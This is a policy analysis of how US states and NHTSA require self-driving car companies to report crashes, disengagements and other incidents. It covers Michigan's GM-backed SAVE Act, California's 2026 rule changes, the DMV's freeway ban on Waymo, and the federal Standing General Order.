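GM defended the restriction on safety grounds. Lightsey said the technology depended on public acceptance, and that one company putting unsafe cars on the road could do a lot of harm. This is a reasonable concern. The 2023 Cruise crash set back GM's own robotaxi business, even though GM's argument implied that people could trust established carmakers like itself.

But the restriction was a poor way to address that concern. Michigan's law sorts companies by whether they make cars, which has little to do with how well their software drives. A carmaker can certify itself without passing a driving test. If the legislature had wanted to keep unsafe software off the roads, it could have set a standard and let any company try to meet it.

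Rival carmakers and technology companies made a similar objection. The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which then included Ford, Volvo, Lyft, Uber and Waymo, said the bills would favor one company and keep life-saving technology from the public. Audi and its parent, Volkswagen, worried that the bills could exclude a car Audi planned to sell the next year, which still needed a driver ready to take over. Audi's head of government affairs said GM had so far been unwilling to change the bills.

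#### Where it failed

GM's proposal failed in several states. In Colorado, state representative Faith Winter said legislators "didn't want to pick winners and losers". In Arizona, legislators and the governor's staff met GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and other companies in January 2017. State senator Bob Worsley said GM was the only company in favor of its proposal, which he called protectionist. Arizona legislators did not take it up.

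In Maryland, a House committee rejected the bill on March 14, 2017, according to LegiScan's *Vehicle Laws* (2017), and a Senate committee rejected the Senate version three days later. Georgia passed a self-driving law, SB 219, but it defines a fully autonomous vehicle by what the vehicle can do, regardless of who makes it.

Michigan is the best example of entry-barrier capture among these state laws. GM wanted the restriction, worked to get it and benefited from it, and the safety argument for it is weak. The compromise for technology companies makes the example less clear-cut, because Michigan may not have shut them out. The other states show that such barriers can be hard to obtain, because the companies GM wanted to exclude also had lobbyists and all had a reason to oppose them.

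#### What the SAVE Act did for crash reporting

Unlike AB 511 and SB 1298, GM's bills included a crash-reporting duty. Michigan requires a manufacturer running a SAVE project to keep incident records and send "periodic summaries" about safety to the state and to NHTSA. The Michigan Legislature's *MI SB0996* already contained this requirement when it was introduced, so critics did not win it as a later concession.

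The duty is weak, however, because the law does not define an incident, set a deadline or give the public access to the summaries. A carmaker could claim to comply by sending either one page a year listing its serious crashes or a monthly list of every scrape. The cars must record data from before a crash, but the manufacturer decides how far back the recording goes, whereas California had set a minimum of 30 seconds. Companies that only test their cars in Michigan come under a different section, which requires no summaries.

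Maryland's bill was slightly stricter. It would have required quarterly summaries of crash and safety records and set fines of up to $10,000 for violations. The committees rejected the bill, possibly because it limited competition, and the reporting requirement failed with it. The rivals' reported objections were all about who could enter the market, not the crash reporting rules.

### Arizona and Texas

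Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, set the state's policy by executive order, without a vote in the legislature. His 2015 order told state agencies to take "any necessary steps" to support testing. A 2018 order required companies to submit documents to the state's transportation department before testing without a human operator. Another order that year set up an institute where companies and public universities could work together. *State of the Practice of Crash Reporting in the U.S.* (Acharya, Rahman and Mekker, 2024) includes these orders in its review of state laws.

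Uber was in close contact with Ducey's office. In March 2018, The Guardian reported, citing emails it had obtained, that Uber had begun testing in Phoenix in August 2016 without telling the public, and that the governor's office had encouraged the company. The story appeared ten days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The emails are evidence that Uber lobbied Ducey's office and that the office was receptive, but they don't show that Uber wrote the 2015 order. Ducey also had his own reason to keep the rules light, because he was competing with California for test fleets. None of his orders required companies to report crashes or disengagements.

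Texas passed its main self-driving law, SB 2205, in 2017. It lets self-driving cars operate with nobody inside if they meet certain conditions. After a crash, the same rules apply as for any other vehicle, and the company doesn't have to file a separate report. The law also bars cities from regulating self-driving cars, so Austin can't write its own reporting rule for the robotaxis on its streets. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorization before running driverless vehicles commercially. The role of individual companies in these two laws is much less clear than GM's role in Michigan.

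Legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles in 2025, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*. Its August count listed new laws in Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia, but not the one in Texas. Much of the legislation updated definitions, while other measures dealt with insurance, permits, licensing and road testing. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a driver in self-driving commercial vehicles. Crash reporting came up in Maryland, where a bill introduced that January, the General Assembly's *Vehicle Laws* (2025), proposed requiring manufacturers to report any collision to the state.

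### Bars on city rules

A state can preempt its cities, just as Congress can preempt states. *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State* (Gosselin, 2015) describes an early example, a 2015 Tennessee law that stops local governments from banning a car solely because it drives itself. Illinois passed a similar measure in 2017. Texas's law goes further, covering regulation in general as well as bans. A narrower Michigan rule, added in 2022, overrides conflicting local ordinances about roads the state has set aside for automated vehicles.

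There is a practical case for these laws. A robotaxi in a large metropolitan area may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and its operator would find it impractical to change the software or the reporting form at each one. Cities also have fewer engineers than states.

The best-known critic is Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years. He told a congressional subcommittee in July 2023 that state preemption of local rules "has been making things worse instead of better". *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) lists robotaxis that had run over fire hoses in use, dragged downed power lines along a street and blocked emergency vehicles. A city's fire department sees such problems first, but if the state has barred the city from acting, the city can only complain to officials who may be hundreds of miles away.

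A rule that covers only crashes would also miss incidents like these when the robotaxi hits nothing, as may happen when it stops in front of a fire engine. Koopman wanted companies to report any case in which a car substantially blocked a lane for more than 60 seconds after a safety stop. A city that could make its own rules might have asked for something similar.

His examples are convincing evidence that robotaxis caused trouble for cities, but weaker evidence that preemption was to blame. He did not compare states that bar local rules with states that allow them. Some of the incidents happened in San Francisco, and California's 2012 law contains no explicit bar on local rules, though state agencies issue the permits. A fair test would compare how quickly companies fixed such problems in the two groups of states.

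### What the laws require companies to report

The table covers the reporting terms in each law or order, and includes rules that agencies made later only where noted. "Unclear" means that no particular company's role is well documented.

| State | Year | Documented company role | Crash report | Disengagement report | Bar on local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (AB 511) | 2011 | Google promoted the bill and helped shape the DMV's rules | Left to the DMV | Left to the DMV | No |
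| California (SB 1298) | 2012 | Google lobbied for it from the start | Not in the law; the DMV added one later | Not in the law; the DMV added one later | No |
| Tennessee (SB 598) | 2015 | Unclear | No | No | Yes, on bans |
| Arizona (executive orders) | 2015 and 2018 | Uber was in contact with the governor's office | No | No | No |
| Michigan (SAVE Act) | 2016 | GM lobbied for it | Periodic summaries, for SAVE projects only | No | Only for automated roadways, since 2022 |
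| Maryland (SAVE bill, rejected) | 2017 | GM asked a senator to introduce it | Quarterly summaries | No | No |
| Illinois (HB 791) | 2017 | Unclear | No | No | Yes, on bans |
| Texas (SB 2205) | 2017 | Unclear | Ordinary duties after a crash only | No | Yes |

None of these laws requires a disengagement report. California's requirement came from its DMV, and few other states had one by 2022, according to Streetsblog USA's *State and Federal Officials Are Asleep at the Wheel on AV Safety* (2022). Which company lobbied hardest for a state's law does not explain the pattern, since Google was behind the laws in both Nevada and California, and GM's bills covered crashes more fully than either. In California, the DMV's later use of its powers mattered more than the text of the law.

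### The survey of state reporting practice

Acharya, Rahman and Mekker, three engineers at Utah State University, carried out the broadest study of how states record self-driving car crashes, with funding from the US Department of Transportation. They reviewed 514 state bills on automated and connected vehicles, up to 2022. States had enacted 109 of them, but only 24 dealt with crash reporting, while 59 dealt with commercial operation.

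They also sent a questionnaire to the officials in charge of crash reporting in all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and checked each state's crash report form and manual. These forms, which police officers fill in after any crash, are separate from the reports that companies file. A police form can reveal a crash that a company failed to report, but only if the officer records that the car was driving itself.

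Acharya and colleagues found that nine states had some way of recording automation: Arizona, Colorado, Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Mississippi, Nebraska, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Another 25, counting Puerto Rico, had no standard way of doing so. They had no result for the other 18 places, including California.

Even the nine states did not record automation in the same way. Most used the six SAE levels, but Arizona's form had only a box for whether the vehicle was autonomous, so an analyst could not have used these forms to compare Level 2 crashes in Arizona and Ohio. Pennsylvania's manual told officers to record automation, but the form had no space for it. Officials there said companies also had to report directly to the state.

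In Texas, staff had to identify crashes involving self-driving cars by reading officers' written accounts. The state had updated its crash report form in 2022 without adding a box for automation, though it planned to add two fields in 2023. If an officer did not mention that a car was driving itself, the state would probably have missed it.

None of the officials' explanations involved companies. A federal guideline had recommended fields for automation in 2017, and several states were waiting for the next edition before changing their forms again. Iowa expected to need until 2026 because of delays to that edition and the time needed to rebuild and test a database. Nevada said crashes involving automation were still very rare, and New Jersey said it had more pressing problems. South Carolina pointed out that an officer at the roadside has no way of knowing what level of automation a car has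 or whether it was on.

These reasons are believable and fit the thin-staffing explanation better than capture. Seventeen of the 25 had revised their forms or manuals since 2018 without adding the fields, even for crashes in which no self-driving company had an interest. The survey is limited evidence on this point because it did not ask about lobbying, and officials might not have mentioned it. Many answers also date from 2021 or 2022, and 19 of the 25 planned to add automation to their forms.

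Cost and delay are a weaker excuse for leaving company crash reports out of a state law than for failing to update a police crash form. Updating the form means redesigning it, retraining thousands of officers and rebuilding a database. To make companies report, a state could write a rule for the few dozen that run self-driving cars, and those companies already have the data. The excuse became weaker still once California had shown that a DMV could collect the reports.

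## Why did California replace its disengagement reports?

California's 2012 law left the rules for testing self-driving cars to the DMV, which issued them in 2014. Companies testing in the state had to report crashes and file a yearly report on disengagements, when the software stopped driving because something had gone wrong or was about to. Journalists used these yearly reports to rank companies. In April 2026 the DMV dropped the disengagement reports and began asking companies to report system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and mileage instead.

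### The original duty

Under the old rule, a disengagement happened when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. According to the California State Assembly, the definition later also covered driverless cars, where a disengagement meant deactivating the technology when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

Test drivers often switch the software off for routine reasons, such as to park or end a shift, and the word "required" in the definition excluded those occasions. In its first report, filed in December 2015, Google said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, but it reported only 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Google noted that the DMV had chosen the definition so that companies would not report every routine switch.

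Each report gave the miles a company had driven in autonomous mode, and when and why its cars had disengaged. Companies had to file these reports only for cars on a testing permit. A company with a deployment permit, which lets it run a commercial service, did not have to send the DMV disengagement or crash reports for its deployed cars, although federal crash reporting rules still applied.

This exemption mattered little while every self-driving car in California was a test car. But Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The old reporting rules left out most of the driving, so the DMV had a good reason to rewrite them regardless of what companies wanted.

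### Why disengagements per mile misled people

People usually compared companies by dividing each one's test miles by its disengagements. For 2018, Waymo's figure was about 11,000 miles per disengagement and Apple's was 1.1. Taken literally, these figures meant that Waymo's software was about 10,000 times more reliable than Apple's.

Much of the gap came from how the two companies counted. Apple at first reported almost every time its software stopped driving, whatever the reason. In July 2018 it started to single out "important" disengagements, and it counted 28 of these in the next 56,000 miles or so, about one every 2,000 miles. This rate was nearly 2,000 times lower than before, mainly because Apple had changed what it counted.

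Even careful companies had to decide what "required" meant. Of Google's 341 disengagements, 69 were takeovers by test drivers for safety. Google replayed these in a simulator and concluded that the car would otherwise have hit something in 13 of them. It reported all 69, but a company that counted only the simulated collisions could have reported 13 and claimed to be following the same rule.

The choice of roads also affects the figure. A car tested on wide suburban roads will need less help than one tested in central San Francisco, and the reports did not break mileage down by type of road. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, went from about 200 miles per disengagement in 2018 to about 18,000 in 2019, ahead of Waymo. Its software may well have improved, but it had only six disengagements in 108,000 miles in 2019, and six more would have halved its figure. Waymo drove about 1.45 million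 test miles that year, so luck affected its figure much less.

The measure could also make testing more dangerous, because a company that cared about its ranking had a reason to prefer test drivers who were slower to take control. If a car drifts toward a parked truck, a driver who grabs the wheel immediately may add a disengagement to the company's total. Waiting two seconds to see whether the car corrects itself may avoid the disengagement, but the car may also hit the truck.

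Companies had complained about disengagement reports for years. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, wrote in 2020 that it was a myth that disengagements showed whether a company was ready for commercial service. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Koopman, who has criticized the industry on many other points, also warned that the measure discourages drivers from intervening. Criticism from both sides makes it more likely that the measure was poor.

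That is a good argument against ranking companies by disengagements, but a weaker one against collecting the reports. If a company's drivers had to take over at roadworks 15 times in a year, the DMV could learn from those 15 descriptions even if the company's total meant nothing.

### The new reports

The DMV published a draft of the new rules in August 2024 and a formal proposal on April 25, 2025. It revised the text twice after a comment period and a public hearing, and the final version was approved on April 28, 2026. Some provisions took effect immediately and others over the following months, according to the California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

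The system failure report directly replaces the disengagement report. A company must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, prevents the system from driving reliably. For example, the company must file a report if a laser sensor stops working on a test drive and the driver takes the wheel as a result.

#### Stranded cars

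A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, the road's speed limit, and what it tried before a human took over. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once.

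This fills a serious gap, because the DMV had known of these incidents only through social media and news reports, as the California State Assembly notes. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority described 911 calls about stopped robotaxis that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

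The definition is still narrower than it looks. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times asking it to move cars, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. But the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself does not seem to meet the definition. A car that moves after a remote assistant suggests a new route does not seem to meet it either, because the rules do not count advice as driving. Many of the 1,593 stops might therefore not have been reportable. The 60-second limit that Koopman proposed to Congress would probably have covered far more of them.

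#### Hard braking

Companies must also report hard braking by test cars in autonomous mode. A braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 meters per second (m/s) of speed while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or higher.

In everyday units, 3 m/s is 6.7 mph, and slowing at 5 m/s² means losing about 11 mph every second, roughly half of what gravity would do to a falling object. Suppose a test car is traveling at 35 mph:

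- If it brakes at just over 5 m/s² for half a second, it loses about 2.5 m/s and slows to 29.4 mph. The company doesn't have to report this, because the car lost too little speed.
- If it brakes equally hard for slightly longer, 0.6 seconds, it loses 3 m/s and slows to 28.3 mph. The company has to report this.
- If it brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, it also loses 3 m/s, and the company has to report it.
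- If it brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, it loses 3.2 m/s. The company doesn't have to report this, because the braking was too short.

The limits on speed and time together exclude brief jabs at the brakes, which would otherwise fill the reports. The company must state where each event happened, how much speed the car lost and how the car's software classified the object it braked for. The classification is the most useful of these because it helps distinguish good driving, such as braking hard for a child in the road, from braking hard for a plastic bag, which needlessly risks a rear-end collision. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly cites.

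But the hard-braking rule applies only to cars on a testing permit, so companies don't have to report hard braking by robotaxis carrying paying passengers under a deployment permit. The rule also excludes streets with speed limits of 25 or 30 mph, where robotaxis do much of their driving. If a commercial fleet developed the kind of braking fault that led to Cruise's recall, the DMV would more likely learn about it from crash reports than from braking reports.

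#### Mileage, and which permits each duty covers

Finally, companies must report vehicle miles traveled under both testing and deployment permits. The federal form does not include mileage, which is needed to compare fleets by rate. For example, a fleet with 40 immobilizations in 8 million miles (one per 200,000 miles) would have done better than a fleet with ten in 1 million miles (one per 100,000).

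| What companies report | Before April 2026 | Testing permit now | Deployment permit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Testing only | No | No |
| System failures | No | Yes, if a test driver takes over | Yes on paper, but only if a test driver takes over |
| Immobilizations | No | Yes, for driverless cars | Yes, for driverless cars |
| Hard braking | No | Yes | No |
| Miles traveled | Testing only | Yes | Yes |
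| Crashes | Testing only | Yes | Yes |

The California State Assembly lists system failure reports as a duty for both kinds of permit. But according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the final text, the duty applies only when a test driver takes over. A commercial robotaxi has no test driver, so if a sensor fails and the car pulls safely into a parking space, the company seems required to file neither a system failure report nor an immobilization report.

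### Who asked for the change?

According to the California DMV, "stakeholders" wanted reports of system failures to replace disengagement reports, to avoid the burden of reporting many routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV doesn't name these stakeholders in its explanation.

They were most likely companies or their trade associations, though this is an inference from the fact that only companies have to fill in the reports. Carmakers and technology companies attended the public hearing in June 2025, but so did consumer advocates, privacy advocates and local transportation agencies, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the first revision. The DMV credits "the autonomous vehicle industry" for some other changes, such as new definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants, but not for this one.

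The DMV had drafted the new measure before this round of comments. Its April 2025 proposal already defined this kind of system failure in the rules for deployed vehicles. At least some commenters supported using the measure for test vehicles too, in place of disengagements, and the DMV agreed.

Commenters won other changes. The California DMV had proposed that companies running self-driving trucks submit every route and local road they would use, but it dropped this after commenters called it burdensome. It also proposed changing how long testing permits last, then kept them at two years. It justified both decisions partly by arguing that monthly or quarterly data from the new reports, and its new power to ask companies about particular incidents, would give it enough information about how the vehicles were performing. Any gap in the reports therefore matters more, because the DMV gave up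 other checks expecting the reports to be good.

Companies did not get everything they wanted. To obtain a permit, they must now submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to Covington, commenters objected that the DMV's version went further than industry standards, and the DMV rejected the objection. It did agree to let companies describe how their evidence supports the case instead of submitting all of it.

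### Was the old rule as broad as the DMV said?

The DMV gave two reasons for dropping disengagement reports. It said that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", which is true at least of the totals, and that the former section 227.50 required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

The old definition does not support the second reason. It covered only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, so a driver switching the software off to buy lunch did not count as a disengagement. If companies were reporting routine deactivations, they were reporting more than the rule required.

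Precautionary takeovers are less clear. Suppose a test car in San Francisco approaches a cyclist who is passing a double-parked van. The test driver isn't sure the car will leave her enough room, so he takes the wheel and slows down. Engineers later find from the recording that the software had detected the cyclist and was about to brake anyway.

Nothing had failed, so under the old definition the company had to report the takeover only if safe operation required it. In hindsight it didn't, and the company could leave it out. But the driver reasonably thought it was necessary, so a cautious company might report it. On the DMV's account of the old rule, the company had to report it. Under the new rule, the company has nothing to report because nothing malfunctioned.

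If every takeover were like this one, the new rule would be an improvement. The company would not have to file a pointless report, and the driver would have no reason to hesitate before taking over.

Suppose the recording shows that the software had mistaken the cyclist for part of the van and would have hit her. Every sensor was working, and the software ran as its engineers had written it. The company clearly had to report this under the old rule, because safety required the driver to act.

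The new rule doesn't make clear whether a company must report that its software failed to recognize a cyclist. The definition covers a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis", including situations in which the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. The DMV could argue that software that can't recognize a cyclist is not driving reliably. The company could argue that one mistake by a working system is not a malfunction, and certainly not a sustained one. If the company is right, California has stopped collecting some of its most useful reports, those in which the equipment was fine but the car was about to do something dangerous.

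The DMV could have addressed overreporting with a narrower change, by keeping the second half of the old definition and telling companies how to apply it. For instance, it could have counted a takeover only if a simulated replay showed that the car would have hit something or broken a traffic law. Companies would then have reported the case of the misread cyclist but not the harmless one. But the rule would have relied on each company's own simulator.

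The change is some evidence of capture that weakens regulation. People who were probably from the industry asked the DMV to drop a reporting duty, and the DMV did so, misdescribing the old rule in one of its two reasons. But the old measure was poor, as independent critics had said, and the DMV replaced it with other measures and gave companies new duties.

### Crash reports for deployed cars

The most important addition is probably crash reporting. Under the 2018 rules, a company had to report crashes to the DMV only for cars on a testing permit, though the DMV received data on deployed cars' crashes anyway. Companies must now report crashes to the DMV whichever permit the car is on, in the same format the federal government uses.

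Because California and NHTSA share a format, companies don't have to describe one crash in two different ways, and researchers can compare California's reports with those from other states. If NHTSA withdrew its General Order, companies would still have to send California the same form. But the state may be less protected if NHTSA weakens the order gradually, because a field removed from the federal form might disappear from California's too.

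### Tickets without fines

When a driverless car runs a red light, there is no driver for a police officer to ticket. In 2024, partly in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the California legislature passed AB 1777. Under the law, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can instead issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Covington gives the start date for these notices as July 1, 2026, but the California State Assembly gives it as January 1.

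The notice records the alleged violation, the license plate, the time and place, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car had put someone in clear danger. The DMV can ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

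These notices improve reporting because they can cover dangerous driving that causes no injury or damage. They also rely on a police officer's observation, whereas the company decides whether a takeover or a stop meets the definition for its other reports.

But the DMV gets the notice from the company. The California State Assembly points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it isn't clear how they could check whether the company had forwarded the notice. If the company lost or ignored it, the DMV might never learn of it. Requiring the officer to send the DMV a copy would fix this with little extra work.

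The notices also carry no set penalty. A person who keeps running red lights pays fines and can eventually lose their license. If a company gets 200 notices, the DMV decides what to do, and it can use them as evidence for restricting or suspending the company's permit.

The DMV also has more ways to act on what it learns. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted formally against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Under the new rules it can order such a cut, and it can restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive.

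### The order barring Waymo from freeways

In November 2026 the DMV used this kind of restriction against Waymo, the country's largest robotaxi company, after problems that began in spring. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times on April 11 and 19. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company found that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

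Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It bars Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway and covers both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard", saying they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the new incidents came after earlier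 restrictions and corrective actions.

Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo may still test its cars on California freeways with a trained specialist aboard, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

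#### How did the DMV find out?

The incident on Interstate 280 became public through a video filmed by someone in the front row of stopped traffic. It shows the Waymo edging toward a gap beside the patrol cars, and it had more than 3.3 million views by November 17, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The Highway Patrol then confirmed to local media what had happened. Since the Highway Patrol was at the scene, it could also have told the DMV directly.

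No public record shows who reported the Burlingame incident. In statements quoted by news outlets, the DMV described both incidents without saying how it had learned of either. Waymo may have told the DMV. After the spring incidents, the company said it had notified state and federal regulators itself, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Highway workers or the police could equally have reported it. So there is no good basis for saying whether company reports caught the problem.

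It is easier to work out whether the new rules required Waymo to report what happened. For the most part they did not:

- Nothing hit anything on Route 101, and nobody has described a collision on Interstate 280, so Waymo had no crash to report.
- The cars were driverless, so no test driver could take over, and the system failure duty did not apply.
- The car on Interstate 280 rejoined the stopped traffic by itself, so it was not an immobilization. The Burlingame cars would count only if one had got stuck and needed a person to move it.
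- Hard braking by a car on a deployment permit is not reportable.

A notice of noncompliance could have covered either incident, but only if an officer saw a violation and chose to write the notice. The old disengagement report would not have helped, because it covered only test cars and companies filed it once a year.

In California, a company doesn't owe the DMV a routine report when its robotaxis drive at speed into a lane full of construction workers, even repeatedly, as long as nobody gets hit. This is among the most dangerous things a robotaxi can do. If the DMV learns of a particular incident, it can demand details from the company under a power that Covington describes as covering traffic violations and risky behavior by the vehicle.

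## What does the federal crash-reporting order require?

The federal General Order would not have required a report on the California freeway incidents either, because it covers only crashes. But it applies in every state. In Phoenix, it is a robotaxi company's main reporting duty, since Arizona's executive orders never required companies to file crash reports.

### Why NHTSA used an order

NHTSA issued the General Order on June 29, 2021, under section 30166(g) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which lets the agency require "any person to file reports" by "general or special order". A rule would normally have required NHTSA to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, which can take years. The order needed only the chief counsel's signature and delivery to the companies, which had to start reporting ten days later under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021).

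Speed is the most likely reason NHTSA chose this route, though the order does not explain the choice. The agency stressed that the technology was changing quickly and that companies were already testing it on public roads. Its existing early warning reports came only quarterly and did not identify automated vehicles. NHTSA also needed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to approve the paperwork. It requested emergency approval on June 29 and received a six-month approval the next day, according to NHTSA (2021).

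An agency can weaken an order as quickly as it can issue one. When NHTSA narrowed the General Order in April 2025, it relied on comments about earlier versions. In March 2026, more than eight months after the changes took effect, it invited comments on the paperwork for the new version, and then left the order unchanged.

Each version of the order lasts three years from the day NHTSA issues it, so the current one expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or finishes the permanent rule it is planning.

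### Who has to report

NHTSA sent the original order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They included most large carmakers, Waymo, Cruise and Tesla, but also Apple, Nvidia, Verizon and a bus agency in Livermore, California. The list is broad because the order covers companies that make parts of a driving system as well as those that build or run the cars. A software supplier is responsible for reporting crashes of any car that uses its software, even if another company built the car and a third operates it.

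The daily penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report began at $22,992 and has risen through routine annual adjustments. The cap on a related series of violations has always been about 5,000 times the daily penalty. A company would reach the cap in more than 13 years with one missing report, or in 50 days with 100. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to force a company to report.

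### What counts as a crash

The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that hits a wall without any actual or alleged damage or injury has not crashed under this definition.

A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact or somebody alleges that it did. For example, if a robotaxi swerves out of its lane and a van hits a lamp post while avoiding it, the robotaxi was involved in the crash. If the van stops in time, there is no crash to report. NHTSA refused in 2026 to require reports of near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies.

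The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, verified or not, including the car's own data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. Suppose a driver emails a carmaker on Monday to say that she was using its Level 2 system when the car hit a cyclist. The company has until Saturday to report the crash, even if its engineers think she had switched the system off. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) defends this on the grounds that waiting for verification would delay reports, and the agency wants them while the evidence is fresh.

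This definition is broad, but it doesn't require a company to find out about crashes. NHTSA says a company must report new information it receives but doesn't have to seek more. A carmaker whose cars transmit little data therefore has less to report, and the order gives it no reason to make them transmit more.

Every version of the order has included the 30-second engagement window. NHTSA says the window allows for the time it takes to hand over control between software and driver, and for drivers' confusion about which is in control. At 60 mph a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software. In 2023 NHTSA extended the definition of "engaged" to include failed attempts to switch the system on. If a driver presses the button, takes her hands off the wheel and doesn't notice that the system hasn't started, the resulting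 crash can count.

### How the order changed

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The table leaves out NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) because it only replaced a PDF form with a web form. The dates in the table are when each version took effect.

| Event | July 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or trip to hospital | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
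| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | One day, if involved in the crash | One day, if involved in the crash | Five days, if struck |
| Air bag deployment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away, ADS | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | One day | Five days | No report |
| Any other ADS crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000 or an exception applies |
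| Several companies responsible for one crash | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| No crashes that month | Nil report | Nil report | No report |

The 2023 changes were modest. NHTSA (2021) had decided by December 2021 to allow five days to report crashes in which the only trigger was a tow-away or an air bag, but it did not amend the order until April 2023. In *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023) describe the amendment as addressing industry concerns and writing down some practices that NHTSA already required.

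The third amendment went much further, replacing the remaining one-day reports with five-day ones, as Auto Innovators (2021), the carmakers' association, had requested. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared for OMB in 2026, the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker because a company with something to hide is the least likely to contact the agency.

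The 2025 amendment also narrowed the rule for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the order calls vulnerable road users. Previously, a crash was reportable if one of them was involved, even if they had only allegedly caused it by influencing how a vehicle drove. Now their involvement makes a crash reportable only if a vehicle strikes them. If a car using Level 2 assistance swerves late around a cyclist and hits a lamp post, but no air bag deploys and no one goes to hospital, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash. In its public list of the 2025 changes, NHTSA mentions neither this change nor the end of Level 2 tow-away reports. It says only that the amendment "refines the scope" of reportable crashes, and gives the $1,000 threshold as an example.

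NHTSA also now requires fewer updates. Companies used to have to send any important new information about any crash they had reported. Now they must update only five-day reports, and only if the new information affects one of nine fields, such as injury severity or the narrative.

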